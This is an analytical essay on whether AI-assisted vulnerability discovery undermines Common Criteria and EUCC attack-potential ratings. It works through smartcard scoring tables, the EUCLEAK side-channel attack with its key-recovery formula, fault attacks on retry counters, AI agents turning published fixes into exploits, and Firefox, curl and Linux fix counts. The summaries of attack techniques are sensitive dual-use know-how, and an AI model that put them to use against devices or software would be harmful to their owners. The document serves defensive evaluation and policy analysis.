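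Evaluators did not always agree even before machines supplied the time and skill. Malacario and colleagues, drawing on an earlier critique, describe vulnerability analysis under the Common Criteria as too generic and subjective. They tried to derive the attack-potential band automatically from CVSS, the most widely used score for the severity of vulnerabilities, and got 12 of 20 cases right. The sample was small and their formula was linear, so the result is weak evidence about whether a better formula would work. They used only flaws found by a single evaluator, since different evaluators might have interpreted the factors differently. This precaution suggests that scores may depend on the evaluator, although the system's main virtue is supposed to be that two laboratories get the same score.

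One could also leave the scores alone and reclassify the attacker. The three-month attack would keep its 16 points as a measure of human work, and a criminal with a good model would count as a High attacker instead of a Basic one. Buyers who used to need AVA_VAN.2 would then ask for AVA_VAN.5. Old certificates would keep their meaning, but the scale has no level above AVA_VAN.5. For public software, that level only means resistance to six months of work by one expert, which a tenfold speed-up would cut to less than three weeks.

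The more serious problem is at the other end of the scale, where machine-assisted attacks on ordinary software cluster between 0 and 9 points and every product fails. A flaw that a model finds in a single $50 run and one that requires a $20,000 search can both take a proficient person a day, so both score 3, even though the difference matters a great deal to a buyer worried about casual criminals.

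New levels would not necessarily help. O'Donoghue argues that people apply the smartcard method in places it was never meant for, and sketches three levels for software attacks instead. The lowest covers attackers with low expertise and limited time, who find obvious flaws using basic fuzzing and publicly accessible tools. The highest covers attackers with high expertise and significant time, who find flaws that require a deep understanding of the code. These levels are a sensible way to sort human attackers, but a strong open-weight model would fit both the lowest and the highest, because it is a publicly accessible tool that takes little of its user's time and can find flaws of the deepest kind.

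## Which protections keep their value when time and skill are cheap?

A machine can supply an attacker's time and skill, but not a laser workstation, a stolen card or a secret key. Rating points for needing these things should therefore keep their value under automation better than points for time and skill. The smartcard rules are a good test of this because most of the attacks they describe involve handling the card.

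### Physical access and equipment

ENISA's smartcard rules score an attack once for identification and once for exploitation, and add the two scores. The February 2025 text gives these points:

| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour; under a day; under a week; under a month; over a month; over four months | 0; 1; 2; 3; 5; 6 | 0; 3; 4; 6; 8; 10 |
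| Expertise | layman; proficient; expert; multiple experts | 0; 2; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public; restricted; sensitive; critical; critical+ | 0; 2; 4; 6; 9 | 0; 2; 3; 5; automatic High |
| Samples used | under 10; under 30; under 100; over 100 | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Equipment | none; standard; specialised; bespoke; multiple bespoke | 0; 1; 3; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6; 8 |
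| Test samples | public; restricted; sensitive; critical | 0; 2; 5; 9 | not allowed |

Test samples are copies of the product with a known key or with some protections switched off, which a developer lends to the laboratory.

If the easiest successful attack scores 15 or less, the card gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

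Effort points can reach 26 at most, 13 for spending over a month on each phase and 13 for needing multiple experts in each. The exceptional four-month step raises the maximum to 29. So effort alone never reaches High. (Any real attack also needs at least a PC, worth 3 points, which would lift the extreme case to 32. But that attack would take several kinds of expert more than four months on every new card, even with a script to follow.)

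ENISA lets an evaluator mark a factor "not practical", and one such mark gives a High rating whatever the other scores are. For time, ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards. For samples, the limit depends on how many cards exist. If the maker produces 20,000, an attack is not practical once it uses up 1,025 cards in identification or 248 in exploitation.

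The ceiling on effort points is reassuring, but the other factors rarely add up to High on their own. Suppose an attack on a card rated High needs bespoke equipment in both phases (11 points), more than a hundred cards in both (9) and critical design information to identify the attack (6). The total is 26, which is only Moderate. ENISA calls it unusual for exploitation to need secret information as well, since the script normally contains whatever the second attacker has to know. The card therefore still needs 5 effort points to keep its High rating.

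How many effort points a machine can remove depends on the instrument. Take an attack that uses a high-end focused ion beam to rewire a chip:

| | By hand | Machine plans the attack | Machine also guides a proficient operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 4 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 2 + 2 |
| Sensitive design data | 4 + 0 | 4 + 0 | 4 + 0 |
| Samples | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
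| Equipment | 5 + 6 | 5 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| Total | 34 | 31 | 26 |

The card's rating stays High even if planning time drops from more than a month to less than a week, because an expert still has to run the instrument. ENISA counts the ability to operate such an instrument as expert skill even when the attack is well known. The rating falls to Moderate only if software can also replace the operator's experience, which seems much harder than writing a script.

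### Delays that the product enforces

An attacker spends some time waiting for the product. In the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's passcode example, an attacker can try 60 of the 5,026 possible codes an hour and needs about 42 hours on average. A better model doesn't shorten this, because the terminal limits how fast the attacker can try codes. If every user chose six digits instead of four, there would be about 151,000 possible codes, and the average search would take 52 days.

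Those 52 days score 7 points for time on the general table, but the rating also depends on how easily the attacker can get access without being discovered. If the attacker can stand at the terminal with no risk of discovery, access adds no points and the product fails at every level. If a month or more of access is difficult to get, access adds 10 points, and the total of 17 is enough for AVA_VAN.3, even though the attacker is a layman with no special equipment.

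An attacker can also shorten the waiting time. The 42-hour average holds only if people choose their codes at random. There are only 366 possible birthdays, so an attacker who expects a birthday needs at most about six hours. The Board's system locks the terminal rather than the account, so ten terminals guessing for the same user would cut the average to about four hours. Such a limit works against an attacker with a thousand copies of a model only if it applies to the target, however many machines are guessing.

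A stricter lockout removes most of these problems. If a card blocks itself permanently after three wrong guesses, a thief has about one chance in 1,675 of guessing a random four-digit code from the Board's example. The thief's remaining option is to attack the counter. A model might find a bug that resets it, and ENISA describes a physical attack that lowers the voltage just as the card records a failed attempt, so that the count can be rolled back. But the counter is a small piece of code, so a developer can check it very thoroughly.

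Short-lived keys stop protecting a system if attacks become fast enough. ENISA gives the example of a card with its own individual key, which the system deactivates within days after the owner reports the loss. An attack that takes a week to extract the key is therefore impractical, and the card gets a High rating. But if a machine shortens the attack to an afternoon, the key is still valid when the attacker gets it, and its short lifetime gives no protection. A short lifetime protects the key only if something physical keeps the attack slow, or if the lifetime is shorter than even a fast attack. ENISA contrasts this with a key shared by the whole system, where an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

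Detection has a similar limit. Regular patrols may catch someone who needs two weeks at a machine, but the Board says that this reasoning doesn't apply to a product that attackers can reach over a network. A faster attack also gives the defender less time to notice it.

A long search time protects against an attacker who has to guess, but not against one who already knows the answer. ENISA's rules describe a search for undocumented commands on a smartcard. A basic search covers 65,536 possibilities, which would take under two hours at ten commands a second. When three further parts of the command must also be right, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and the search would take some 3,500 years at the same rate. An attacker with the source code can skip the search and read which commands exist.

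### Secret designs and secret keys

The general table gives 7 points for sensitive design information and 11 for critical information, so undisclosed source code can add more points than three months of work. But a product contains its own design. Anyone with a compiled program has everything the processor needs to run it, and the tedium of reverse engineering was mostly what protected the design.

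Anthropic's findings in closed-source software suggest that language models are good at this kind of tedious work. The findings are enough to reject the assumption that an attacker without the source code has to steal it. But without their details, an evaluator can't tell whether a particular design should lose 3 points or all 11.

We think secrecy should earn points only for what an attacker cannot work out from a copy of the product. For a program that customers download, that is very little. An attacker has to extract firmware locked inside a chip before studying it, so its secrecy is worth about as much as the physical protection around it. ENISA already says that "security by obscurity" would not count as a valid defence against software attacks.

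Protection of even the most closely held design secrets may depend partly on how much human effort an attacker needs. ENISA's highest scored class, critical+, is for information known to only a few people. ENISA reasons in part that modern chip designs consist of huge databases readable only with the developer's special tools, so extracting anything useful takes enormous effort and is likely to be detected, even with an insider's help. That argument would weaken if a model could make sense of such data quickly, though physical protections such as locks on the building would work as before.

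An attacker can't learn a randomly generated key by reading the design. If the chip creates the key itself and never releases it, even the developer doesn't know it. The attacker has to get the chip to leak it, which means a physical attack.

### Can machines help with physical attacks?

Two kinds of physical attack matter most here. In a side-channel attack, the attacker calculates a secret from measurements of the running chip, such as its timing, power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip, for instance with a laser or a voltage spike, to cause an error they can exploit.

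Machine learning is already an accepted part of side-channel work. ENISA's rules describe attackers who train a neural network on a copy of the card whose key they know, then use the network to recover the key of another card. Template attacks, an older method, work similarly but require the assumption that the measurements follow a bell curve, which neural networks do not need. ENISA writes that attacks with a training phase can defeat protected implementations that withstand attacks without one. Against RSA, recovering the key after training may need only a single recording.

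The computing equipment needed to train this kind of attack is easy to get, since ENISA lists high-end graphics cards and signal-analysis software as standard equipment. Finding a card to train on may be harder. If the attacker cannot get a copy with a known or adjustable key, ENISA treats the attack as not practical, so developers have good reason to control their test samples tightly. But ENISA warns that an attacker could train instead on "sibling products", which are similar cards on open sale with fewer protections.

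Language-model agents could take over the planning as well. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSCA, a 2023 system, as the first such agent for physical side channels. The model reads a description of the hardware, writes a script for taking measurements, and improves it using statistics from each test. The survey argues that agents reduce the knowledge and cost such attacks require. That is plausible for the scripting, but the workflow alone doesn't show how many expertise points an agent would remove.

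The evidence is firmer for side channels that need no physical access. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks for information leaking between apps on an iPhone. One part reads the system documentation and proposes things an ordinary app could measure, and another checks whether the app can measure them and whether they reveal anything. The agent found 39 previously unreported sources of leakage. Using these and older ones, an app without special permissions could tell with 96.7% accuracy which of 100 websites the user was visiting. Using only the new sources, it was 90.1% accurate. Xu and colleagues excluded power and electromagnetic measurements, so we can learn little about smartcards from this work, but it does show that an evaluator shouldn't assume a side-channel attack requires a laboratory.

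Agents have also begun to find flaws in security chips by reading their code. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three open-source projects for roots of trust, the components that check a computer's software before it starts. Flaws in the permanent startup code or the circuits are serious because nobody can fix them after the chip is made. The agents received a short description of what each project has to defend against, and tried to prove their findings in the project's own simulator or test system. The maintainers confirmed 64 findings as new security-relevant bugs, although some may be the same bug found in different runs. In a separate test, the system found 17 of 34 known bugs with the stronger of the two models tested.

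MacDonald and colleagues carried out no physical attacks, but their agents looked for missing protection against them. One of the projects, OpenTitan, stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two numbers differ in eight binary digits, so an attacker who flips one digit with a laser can't turn a refusal into an approval. If an agent finds a check without such protection, that finding shows a fault attacker which check to target. The attacker still has to find the right spot on the chip, moment and beam settings, often by trial and error on cards that may destroy themselves.

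Maintainers can disagree about how serious such a finding is. Two of them reviewed the same 56 findings from the systems in the study. One rejected 15 and the other rejected 32, because the second gave more weight to whether the bug was exploitable by itself.

Companies in the hardware business disagree about how far this will go. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) stated in May that AI models had not yet found any notable hardware vulnerabilities, partly because they have far less open chip design than open software to learn from. Arteris expected this to change soon, but it also sells tools for checking the security of chip designs, so it gains if customers worry. The bugs in root-of-trust projects came six months later, but they only partly fulfil the prediction, because five of the six pieces of code in that study were firmware and one was a circuit design.

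Axel Poschmann, a vice president at the cryptography company PQShield, is less worried about side channels. In TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, he argues that language models are good at connecting information across millions of lines of code, while side-channel work requires extracting a signal from careful measurements. He expects AI's advantage there to be "more incremental than transformational". His company also benefits if specialists are still needed, but his distinction is sensible. An attack that people carried out without AI may be the best way to test it, because we can see where they spent their time.

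### EUCLEAK

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published an attack on security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrates the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to prove who they are when they log in. The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic library, where it went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

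The YubiKey proves its identity by signing a message with a private key *d*. For each signature it also picks a fresh random number *k*, which it must keep secret. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and anyone who learns *k* can calculate the private key from them:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Here *h* is a fingerprint of the message and *N* is a publicly known constant. To make the signature, the chip has to compute the inverse of *k*. Infineon's library did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. The time this takes depends on the numbers. For example, the algorithm needs one division for 21 and 7, but six for 21 and 13. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic radiation during these divisions and could work out *k* from the timing, and then *d*.

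Infineon had not published the library, so Roche bought a different card, the Feitian A22, which was a sibling product in ENISA's sense. It contained a similar chip and let him load his own programs and choose his own keys. He could also observe the chip verifying signatures, an operation that uses no secrets and that developers may therefore protect less. He worked out the design without a language model or a leak from Infineon.

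The attacker needs the device for a few minutes. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, but Roche thinks more engineering could reduce that to less than an hour. The measuring equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey, but was confident that the cheaper one would have worked.

We can score the attack roughly on ENISA's table, choosing values that favour the chip:

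| | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | over a month: 5 | under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | multiple experts: 7 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Samples | under ten: 0 | under ten: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Test samples | restricted: 2 | – |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26, which is Moderate and too low for AVA_VAN.5. Using the four-month step and requiring an expert to repeat the attack would raise it to 29, still short of 31. So these chips held a rating they didn't meet even by human standards, because nobody had found the attack. An older NXP security chip was another case. In 2021, NinjaLab published a side-channel attack on it that needed about ten hours with the device.

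Roche's project took two years, but the table gives 5 points for anything over a month, or 6 with the exceptional step. If automation had cut the two years to three weeks, our score would have dropped by only 2 points. Automation would have a much larger effect on whether anyone finds such a flaw. An evaluator has three person-months to test all of a new chip's functions, while Roche spent most of two years on one function.

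Much of that time seems to have gone into thinking rather than measuring. Recording the first 1,000 signatures took about seven hours. Roche then had to guess how the library worked, simulate each guess and compare the result with the recordings, and several attempts failed. Language-model agents already propose and test explanations in this way when they work with software. If they can do the same with recorded signals, the gain would be larger than Poschmann expects, although someone would still have to open the device and place the probe.

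The need for physical access still protected most YubiKey owners. A thief has to take the device, measure it and, to avoid suspicion, return it. For many accounts, the thief also needs the owner's password. NinjaLab advises that logging in with an affected key is safer than logging in without one. The smartcard score gives no points for the need for physical access, since ENISA assumes that the attacker can buy or otherwise obtain the card and study it without a time limit. But as long as each device has its own key, an attacker must obtain every victim's device, and running a thousand copies of an AI model doesn't make that quicker. If all the devices shared one master key, a single successful attack would open them all, and ENISA's general rule would give the attack no points for exploitation.

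## Will automated discovery leave products harder to attack?

Attacking most software doesn't require physically opening a chip, so its best protection against a machine-assisted attacker is to have few flaws left to find. Automated discovery could help, because developers can run the same tools as attackers. They can often do so earlier, since they have the source code and sometimes get the strongest models first. If they fix what they find, later attackers will find fewer flaws and have to work harder.

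Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argued in April 2026 that attackers benefit when humans can find bugs that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of expensive human work on a single bug. It reasoned that this advantage shrinks if machines can find everything humans can. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, is also hopeful about the long run. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes each flaw that developers find and fix as "a door permanently closed".

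The argument that automated discovery will leave products harder to attack assumes that flaws are few enough for developers to find them all, that attackers would have found mostly the same flaws, and that the fixes reach users.

### Evidence from before language models

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted the first two premises. He looked at when people reported flaws in several operating systems and found no clear sign that the supply of flaws was shrinking. If the supply is very large, an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw as a defender. Fixing that flaw then prevents few attacks, but publishing the fix shows attackers how to break into every machine that hasn't installed it.

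Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) got a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*. They followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. They found that 62% of the reported flaws had been in the code since before the study began. People reported fewer of these old flaws over time, as the hopeful argument predicts, but the decline was slow. The median old flaw survived at least 2.6 years.

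Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and went unreported for another two decades. So a fall in reports can mean that few flaws are left, or that people have already found the kind they know how to find.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when found. They estimated that such an exploit stays usable for 6.9 years on average. Outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of a given stock of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, a developer's fixes would disable very few of the exploits an attacker holds.

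### A product with 100 flaws

Suppose a product has 100 exploitable flaws and the developer's search finds and removes 80. An attacker then searches the repaired product with a tool that would also have found 80 of the original 100. If that tool misses the same flaws as the developer's, the attacker finds none of the remaining 20. If the flaws it misses are independent of those the developer's tool misses, the attacker can expect to find 80% of the remaining flaws, or 16.

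Real tools fall somewhere in between. Even in the independent case, the attacker can expect to find 16 flaws, down from 80. The chance that an independent search misses all 20 remaining flaws is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. Because a rating depends on the easiest successful attack, the product's score may be as low as before if any of the 16 takes little effort to find and exploit.

The developer can search again. If every search were independent and found 80% of the flaws still there, the averages would be:

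| Developer's searches | Flaws left | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 12% |

Four such searches would make the product much safer, but independent searches are hard to get. A second run of the same model tends to miss what the first run missed, so a different kind of tool is probably a better choice for the second search.

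The developer doesn't know that there were 100 flaws, but can estimate the total by comparing two searches of the same code, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If two independent searches find 80 flaws each and 64 flaws appear in both, the estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. If both searches miss the same 20 flaws, they find the same 80, the estimate is 80 × 80 / 80 = 80, and the developer wrongly concludes that none remain. Many duplicates are therefore reassuring only if the searches work in different ways.

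### Do later searches find fewer flaws?

Some of the best data comes from Firefox. In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month, according to a Mozilla chart that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. The number rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. April's total exceeded the 258 for all of 2025.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, Anthropic reported. Mythos Preview then found 271. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 that were previously unknown, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The jump from 22 to 271 suggests that a newer model can find many flaws that an earlier one missed. The later drop to 81 may mean that Firefox has few flaws left that these models can find, but it could also reflect a shorter search.

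A rough calculation also suggests a decline since April. Mozilla says it has released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, according to the Russian news report *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026). The chart shows 198 fixes from February to October 2025, so the 2026 figure should be at least 1,386. Subtracting the 560 from February to April leaves about 830 for the next six months, or about 140 a month. That is a third of April's number but still more than six times the 2025 average. The estimate assumes that Mozilla counted fixes the same way in the chart and in its comparison with 2025.

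Counts for individual releases are harder to use. Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities in October, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). But *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error it finds internally, where it used to group them.

The number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release has not yet declined. It was about 500 for several years and is now approaching 2,000, TechSpot (2026) reports. Yan Shoshitaishvili, who helped build Mechanical Phish, and his students at Arizona State University have shown how much the number of flaws found depends on the search method. They had found about 300 kernel flaws using older GPT models when a newspaper reported that Mythos had found 479. They attributed the difference to how Mythos's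 work was organised, gave three GPT models a similar workflow and found about 600. After training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, they reached about 1,000, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026).

The team found flaws faster than it could write them up, so maintainers may not have confirmed all of them. Even so, a developer who stopped after fixing the first 300 would have left hundreds more for anyone with a better method to find.

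The file-transfer tool curl is a much smaller program. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), publishes running totals with each release, which give these figures for 2026:

| Release | Date | Weeks since the last release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | April 29 | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.21.0 | June 24 | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0 | September 2 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 8.23.0 | October 14 | 6 | 22 | 3.7 |

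The dip in the third row probably has little to do with the code, because the maintainers were exhausted and refused all vulnerability reports in July. Some of that month's findings probably arrived later. The last two releases together fixed 31 vulnerabilities in 16 weeks, or 1.9 a week, close to the rate before the pause.

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, also suggests looking at the age of the flaws. Once tools have found nearly all the old ones, new reports should concern only recent mistakes. In the spring of 2026, the average and median ages had not started to fall, so Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to running out of bugs. But this test reacts slowly because the averages cover every vulnerability in curl's history. Of the 188 recorded by April, only eight came from the latest release, and even if all eight had been new, the average would have dropped by only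 about 4%.

The severity of the findings is a little more encouraging. In September, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which could let a malicious server run code on a computer that uploads a file to it. In November the service reported 45 more suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that the maintainers accepted only five, all of low severity. This is consistent with serious flaws running out, but the sample is small, and the maintainers had also become stricter about what they call a vulnerability.

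### Do attackers and developers find the same flaws?

Rediscovery seems much more common now than in RAND's data. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. He said that two people had never reported the same bug before, and that this now happens every day.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication" because people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. The project's documentation now states that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds also wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

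This supports the hopeful argument, because a developer who fixes such a flaw probably removes one that an attacker would soon have found. It is also a reason to repair the residual vulnerabilities that certification tolerates, because if the evaluators used a common model to find a flaw, others with that model are likely to find it too.

But the duplicates only show that people with similar tools agree on the flaws those tools find easily. A different tool might find others. Curl's maintainers regularly ran several conventional code analysers and fixed whatever these reported. Yet in September 2025, a batch of AI-assisted reports led to 50 more fixes, according to the Swedish publication etn.se.

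Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that some of the less serious bugs Claude found were of a kind that fuzzers also catch, while others were logic errors that fuzzers had missed. Using both methods therefore protects a developer better than running the newer tool twice.

### Will discovery decline?

Tony Anscombe, of the security company ESET, thinks vulnerability discovery may be heading for a peak, according to WeLiveSecurity. He reasons that AI could eventually work through the software of the past 30 years, and that developers will check new software with the same tools before releasing it. After that, only better models would find new flaws. He admits this may be "misplaced optimism".

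Stenberg is less sure. In October he expected no slowdown for at least several months. He mentions a suggestion that findings might level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, but points out that the tools are still improving and that developers keep adding flaws with new features and even bug fixes.

Mozilla expects the discoveries to end because it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to remain true because people design software like Firefox so that humans can understand it. This is a good reason to doubt that future models will discover entirely new kinds of flaws. It is much weaker evidence of how many ordinary flaws remain, since an expert who could have found any one of the 271 flaws could not have found them all in a month.

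Discoveries will most likely come in waves. A new model or method finds many flaws, fewer turn up as developers fix them, and the next model starts another wave. Firefox's figures fit this pattern so far. It is unclear whether later waves will be smaller, because the strongest models have been searching this software for less than a year.

Developers also need enough people to keep up. Firefox now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year ago, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Smaller projects can't easily shift that much effort to fixes. Of the 45 findings that curl received in November, 41 were real problems of some kind, and 11 of those were still unfixed when Stenberg described them.

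For a certified product, every fix also creates a new version that the certificate doesn't automatically cover.

### From a published fix to an installed one

Attackers can work out a flaw from its published fix and use it against people who haven't updated. This used to take skill and fast work, but language models have made it much easier, as Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox showed.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) covers all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each one, GLM 5.3 had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when the version came out. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours and produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

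The $1,000 per attack does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. Against the most recent versions, the published fix alone was not enough, and the model also used a second, unpublished flaw. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. So a published fix doesn't always lead to a working attack, although Ament and colleagues warn that a stronger model or better prompts might have succeeded.

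A two-day attack based on a published fix scores only 7 points even if it takes an expert, which is too low for any level. Keeping the source code private offers only limited protection, because models can also compare compiled programs. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows updates.

Mozilla has responded by releasing updates every week and by keeping its tests for fixed bugs secret until the update is out, since a test can reveal how the bug works. Antipov reports that Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox's defences at different times. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside the browser and another to escape its sandbox, so a fix that reveals only one of them is less useful to the attacker.

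Since October 26, curl's maintainers have handled flaws of low and medium severity in public from the first report, because they can't cope with the volume and hope that others will help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

Frequent releases help only people who install them. CERT-EU writes that large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install updates because they must test them first. If a product gets security fixes every week and a company installs each update after 30 days, the company is always about four updates behind. An attacker who needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit will always have a vulnerability to use against that company.

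Finding more flaws can therefore make those who update slowly less safe, as Rescorla feared in 2005. But his alternative of leaving flaws alone has become less attractive. It relied on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaws, and the duplicate reports suggest that they now often would.

Some users can't install a fix at all. An American power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library that its scanner had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because another company's application had installed it, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows applications use the library, and many include their own copy. The problem is worse for hardware with permanent firmware, such as the YubiKey. Owners of keys with the EUCLEAK flaw can only buy new ones or accept the risk.

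## What have certification schemes done so far?

Certification schemes have changed little in response to automated attacks. Their rules allow them to revise the points, reassess a product when threats change and approve urgent fixes, but these procedures were designed for slower changes. The EU updated its smartcard rules in December 2025 without announcing a change to the points. At the field's main conference in autumn 2026, AI was still mainly a topic for talks and panels.

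### Who can change the points?

The smartcard rules have the clearest provision for updates. ENISA writes that the tables, which a group of industry experts put together, "will need to be revised from time to time", typically because computers get faster, tools get cheaper, tools become easier to obtain, or new tools appear. Language models fit all four reasons. However, this passage is about equipment, and a cheap model counts the same as the PC it runs on. Language models could instead make the points for time and expertise outdated, and for those ENISA commits only in general terms to updating the document "whenever needed".

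A new version needs the approval of two bodies. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which brings together the national authorities, endorses the text, and ENISA publishes it. The European Commission then has to amend the regulation behind the EUCC, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The latest smartcard update, version 2, went through these steps in 2025:

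| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The group endorses version 2 | March 11 |
| The Commission sends its draft amendment to trading partners | August 4 |
| The period for comments ends | October 3 |
| The Commission adopts the amendment | December 8 |
| Version 2 becomes binding | December 29 |

The two dates for comments come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025), and the last two from the amendment itself, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). (ENISA's website gives December 16 as the start date, but the amendment took effect on the twentieth day after its publication on December 9.)

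The process took more than nine months after the endorsement, even though the update was small. ENISA lists only a clarification about access to the most closely guarded design information and a reference to a new document. The Commission handled several documents together, so an urgent change on its own might go faster, but a disputed change to the points could take longer.

A new version applies only to evaluations and reassessments that start after it takes effect. If the group endorsed new points for AI-assisted attacks in December 2026, they would become binding in late September 2027 at the same pace. A laboratory that began an evaluation the week before could still use the old points, and the resulting certificate could remain valid until late 2032 or later.

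Changing the points for ordinary software would involve one more body, ISO, because they are set in ISO/IEC 18045. After ISO revised that standard, the Commission would have to amend the EU regulation again before the new points applied, because the regulation names the 2022 edition and the December 2025 amendment left that unchanged. Laboratories may also use the 2008 edition until the end of 2027.

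The Commission reserves AVA_VAN.4 and 5 mostly for smartcards, hardware devices with security boxes, and a few products used in electronic signing. Anything else needs special approval. This limits the damage, because ordinary software seldom gets the ratings for the greatest resistance to attack.

Evaluators can enter shorter attack times under the current rules, so revising them matters most for questions those rules leave open, such as whether an AI model counts as equipment or expertise.

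### How a certificate ages

An EUCC certificate lasts up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees, and people keep finding flaws during that time. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University estimates that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities her team matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after the certification date (reported in Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*). Her estimate comes from a 2024 analysis, so it doesn't include the vulnerabilities that AI found in 2026.

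When the certificate holder, usually the developer, learns of a possible flaw, it has to record and analyse it. If the flaw might affect the certificate, the holder reports it to the certification body. Where applicable, the analysis includes a calculation of attack potential, which leads to one of three outcomes:

| Result of the analysis | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The attack takes more effort than the certified level covers | The flaw is residual, and the certificate stands |
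| The attack takes less effort, and the developer can fix the flaw | The developer proposes a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate |
| The attack takes less effort, and nobody can fix the flaw | The certification body withdraws the certificate |

The European Commission sets no fixed deadline for the analysis of a flaw and asks only that the timing suit the flaw's seriousness. During a review, the certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with the national authority's approval. If the certificate is suspended, the holder must tell buyers and stop advertising the product as certified.

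A second procedure covers products that haven't changed but face new threats. The laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the vulnerability analysis, reusing results that still hold. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The body may order a review at the holder's request or "for other justified reasons", and the arrival of a much better bug-finding tool would seem to qualify.

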